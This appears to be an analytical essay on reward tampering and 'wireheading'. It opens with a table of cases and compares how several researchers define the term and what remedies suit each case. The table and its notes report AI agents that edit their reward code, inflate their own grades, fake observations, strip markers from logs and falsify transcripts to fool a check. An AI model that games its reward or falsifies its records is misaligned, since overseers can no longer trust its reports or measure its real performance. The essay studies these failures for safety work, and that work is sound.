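| Chess agent installs a utility function that always returns 1 | Yes | ? | No | ? | ? | ? |
| Agent steps on a tile that changes the reward for rocks | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent fills its view with fake diamonds | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
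| Agent asks the fool what to gather | No | No | No | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Agent stands under the bucket | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent drinks the whisky | ? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Agent carries off the blocks that store its reward | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent presses a button that resets its needs | ? | No | No | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Model inflates its own grades | No | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
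| Model edits the file that computes its reward | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent drops the markers from its log | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents falsify their transcripts | No | No | No | ? | ? | ? |
| Boat circles for points | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The disputed entries need some explanation:

- The rat's wire ended inside its skull, but the rat did not put it there. The electrode looks like a narrow channel, unless one takes pressing the lever for the task, as Olds and Milner did.
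- The delusion box replaces the reward on its way to the agent, so one could say that it changes the reward function's output. Everitt and colleagues imagine the box around the reward function as well as the agent, and classify it as input tampering.
- All four question marks for the chess agent depend on whether its utility function is part of what measures its reward, since the agent leaves the chess program alone.
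- Asking the fool changes the agent's reward function, which is on Majha and colleagues' list, but they assume that no person updates that function after the agent starts.
- The whisky changes a parameter in the agent's own program. The commenter's examples, however, all involved a change to how the agent scores the world, and the whisky leaves that alone.
- The needs that the button resets belong to the agent, but so does hunger, and few people would call lunch self-modification. As for Armstrong's definition, the best policies press the button once or twice and still pursue the goal, whereas the trained agents kept pressing and rarely reached it.
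- A model's grade passes unchanged through the reward function. The same number is therefore the function's input, its output and the reward signal, and whether writing it counts as tampering with the output or the signal is a matter of taste.
- The check that the agents meant to deceive in July 2026 did not exist, so there was no measurement to manipulate.

No case gets a Yes in every column. Armstrong's example of an AI that rewrites its internal reward counter probably comes closest, although the commenter might object that a counter is not code.

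Only the commenter requires self-modification. Majha and colleagues' phrase "internal structure" suggests this requirement, but their list includes altered observations, so an agent can meet their definition by changing something outside itself. If we moved get_reward() to another computer, the commenter's answer would change from Yes to No and every other answer in that row would stay the same. Most recent writers don't require self-modification either. Cohen and colleagues mention "wireheading" as a name for an agent's intervention in the provision of its own reward, and Hibbard accepts the delusion box as wireheading although the agent cannot change its own program. Everitt, Filan and colleagues went further in their work on the chess agent and reserved the word for interference from outside.

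Armstrong, Majha and colleagues, and Africa and Ting would classify most cases in the table the same way. The narrower definitions overlap much less. For instance, no case clearly fits both the commenter's definition and Gao's.

### Whether to keep the word

One reader asked Armstrong why he separated wireheading from other ways to exploit a reward. All of them are instances of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. The reader thought the same remedies would work for all of them. Designers could find a reward function that matches the real goal, or combine several with diminishing returns, so that exploiting any one of them soon adds little reward. Another commenter replied that different failures might need different remedies.

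The experiments support the reply. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the intended formula did not protect against tampering, because the agent could change the formula by stepping on a tile. The needs in Metoyer's experiment were self-limiting, much as the reader recommended, but nearly all the agents with a reset button still failed to learn the task.

A commenter on Gao's post made a better case for a single category. The commenter would group tampering with the input, the function and the signal because one design prevents them all. An agent that judges plans by its current values, such as a clean floor, will reject all three kinds of tampering.

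Another participant doubted this, because the outcome depends on what the agent values. If designers built its values from the language model GPT-3, it might be tempted by a plan to type a command that would supposedly make it feel amazingly good. An agent trained to predict its rewards would also rate tampering highly if it correctly predicted the reward. A later comment refined the proposal by adding that the agent's values must refer to things in its model of the world.

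With that addition, the single design contains both remedies from the rocks-and-diamonds board, one against the parameter tiles and one against the fake diamonds. Whether designers need one or both depends on which parts of the reward channel the agent can reach.

Africa and Ting instead distinguish wireheading from a badly chosen reward by its remedy. They argue that a badly chosen reward calls for a better specification, whereas wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot come to control its reward signal. This fits their own experiment, where separating the grade from the reward removed the incentive to inflate the grade. It fits Metoyer's less well, because a change to the specification, a large enough penalty for each press, stopped the agents from tampering to escape the task even though the button was still within reach. However, designers can only penalize ways of tampering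 they have thought of, and in this case the experimenter knew about the button.

Tom Everitt told Armstrong that he had moved away from the word "wireheading". He preferred to start with any gap between the reward an agent observes and how well it has really done, then ask whether reward gaming or reward tampering caused it. He divided tampering by whether the agent tampers with its reward function, its observations or the preferences of a user who gives feedback. He thought people could understand "reward function tampering" without looking up a definition. In these terms, Armstrong's wireheading was roughly "tampering with goal measurement".

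The table supports Everitt. Engineers told only that an agent has wireheaded can't tell whether to protect a camera, a program or a memory register. Those who defend the distinctions are right that they matter, but the useful ones are between the parts an agent changes, and "wireheading" covers several of those parts. Papers still use the word. Metoyer uses it in the title of a November 2026 paper, but also specifies that the button changes the need levels that the reward function reads and not the function itself, so readers can see why protecting the reward program would not have helped.
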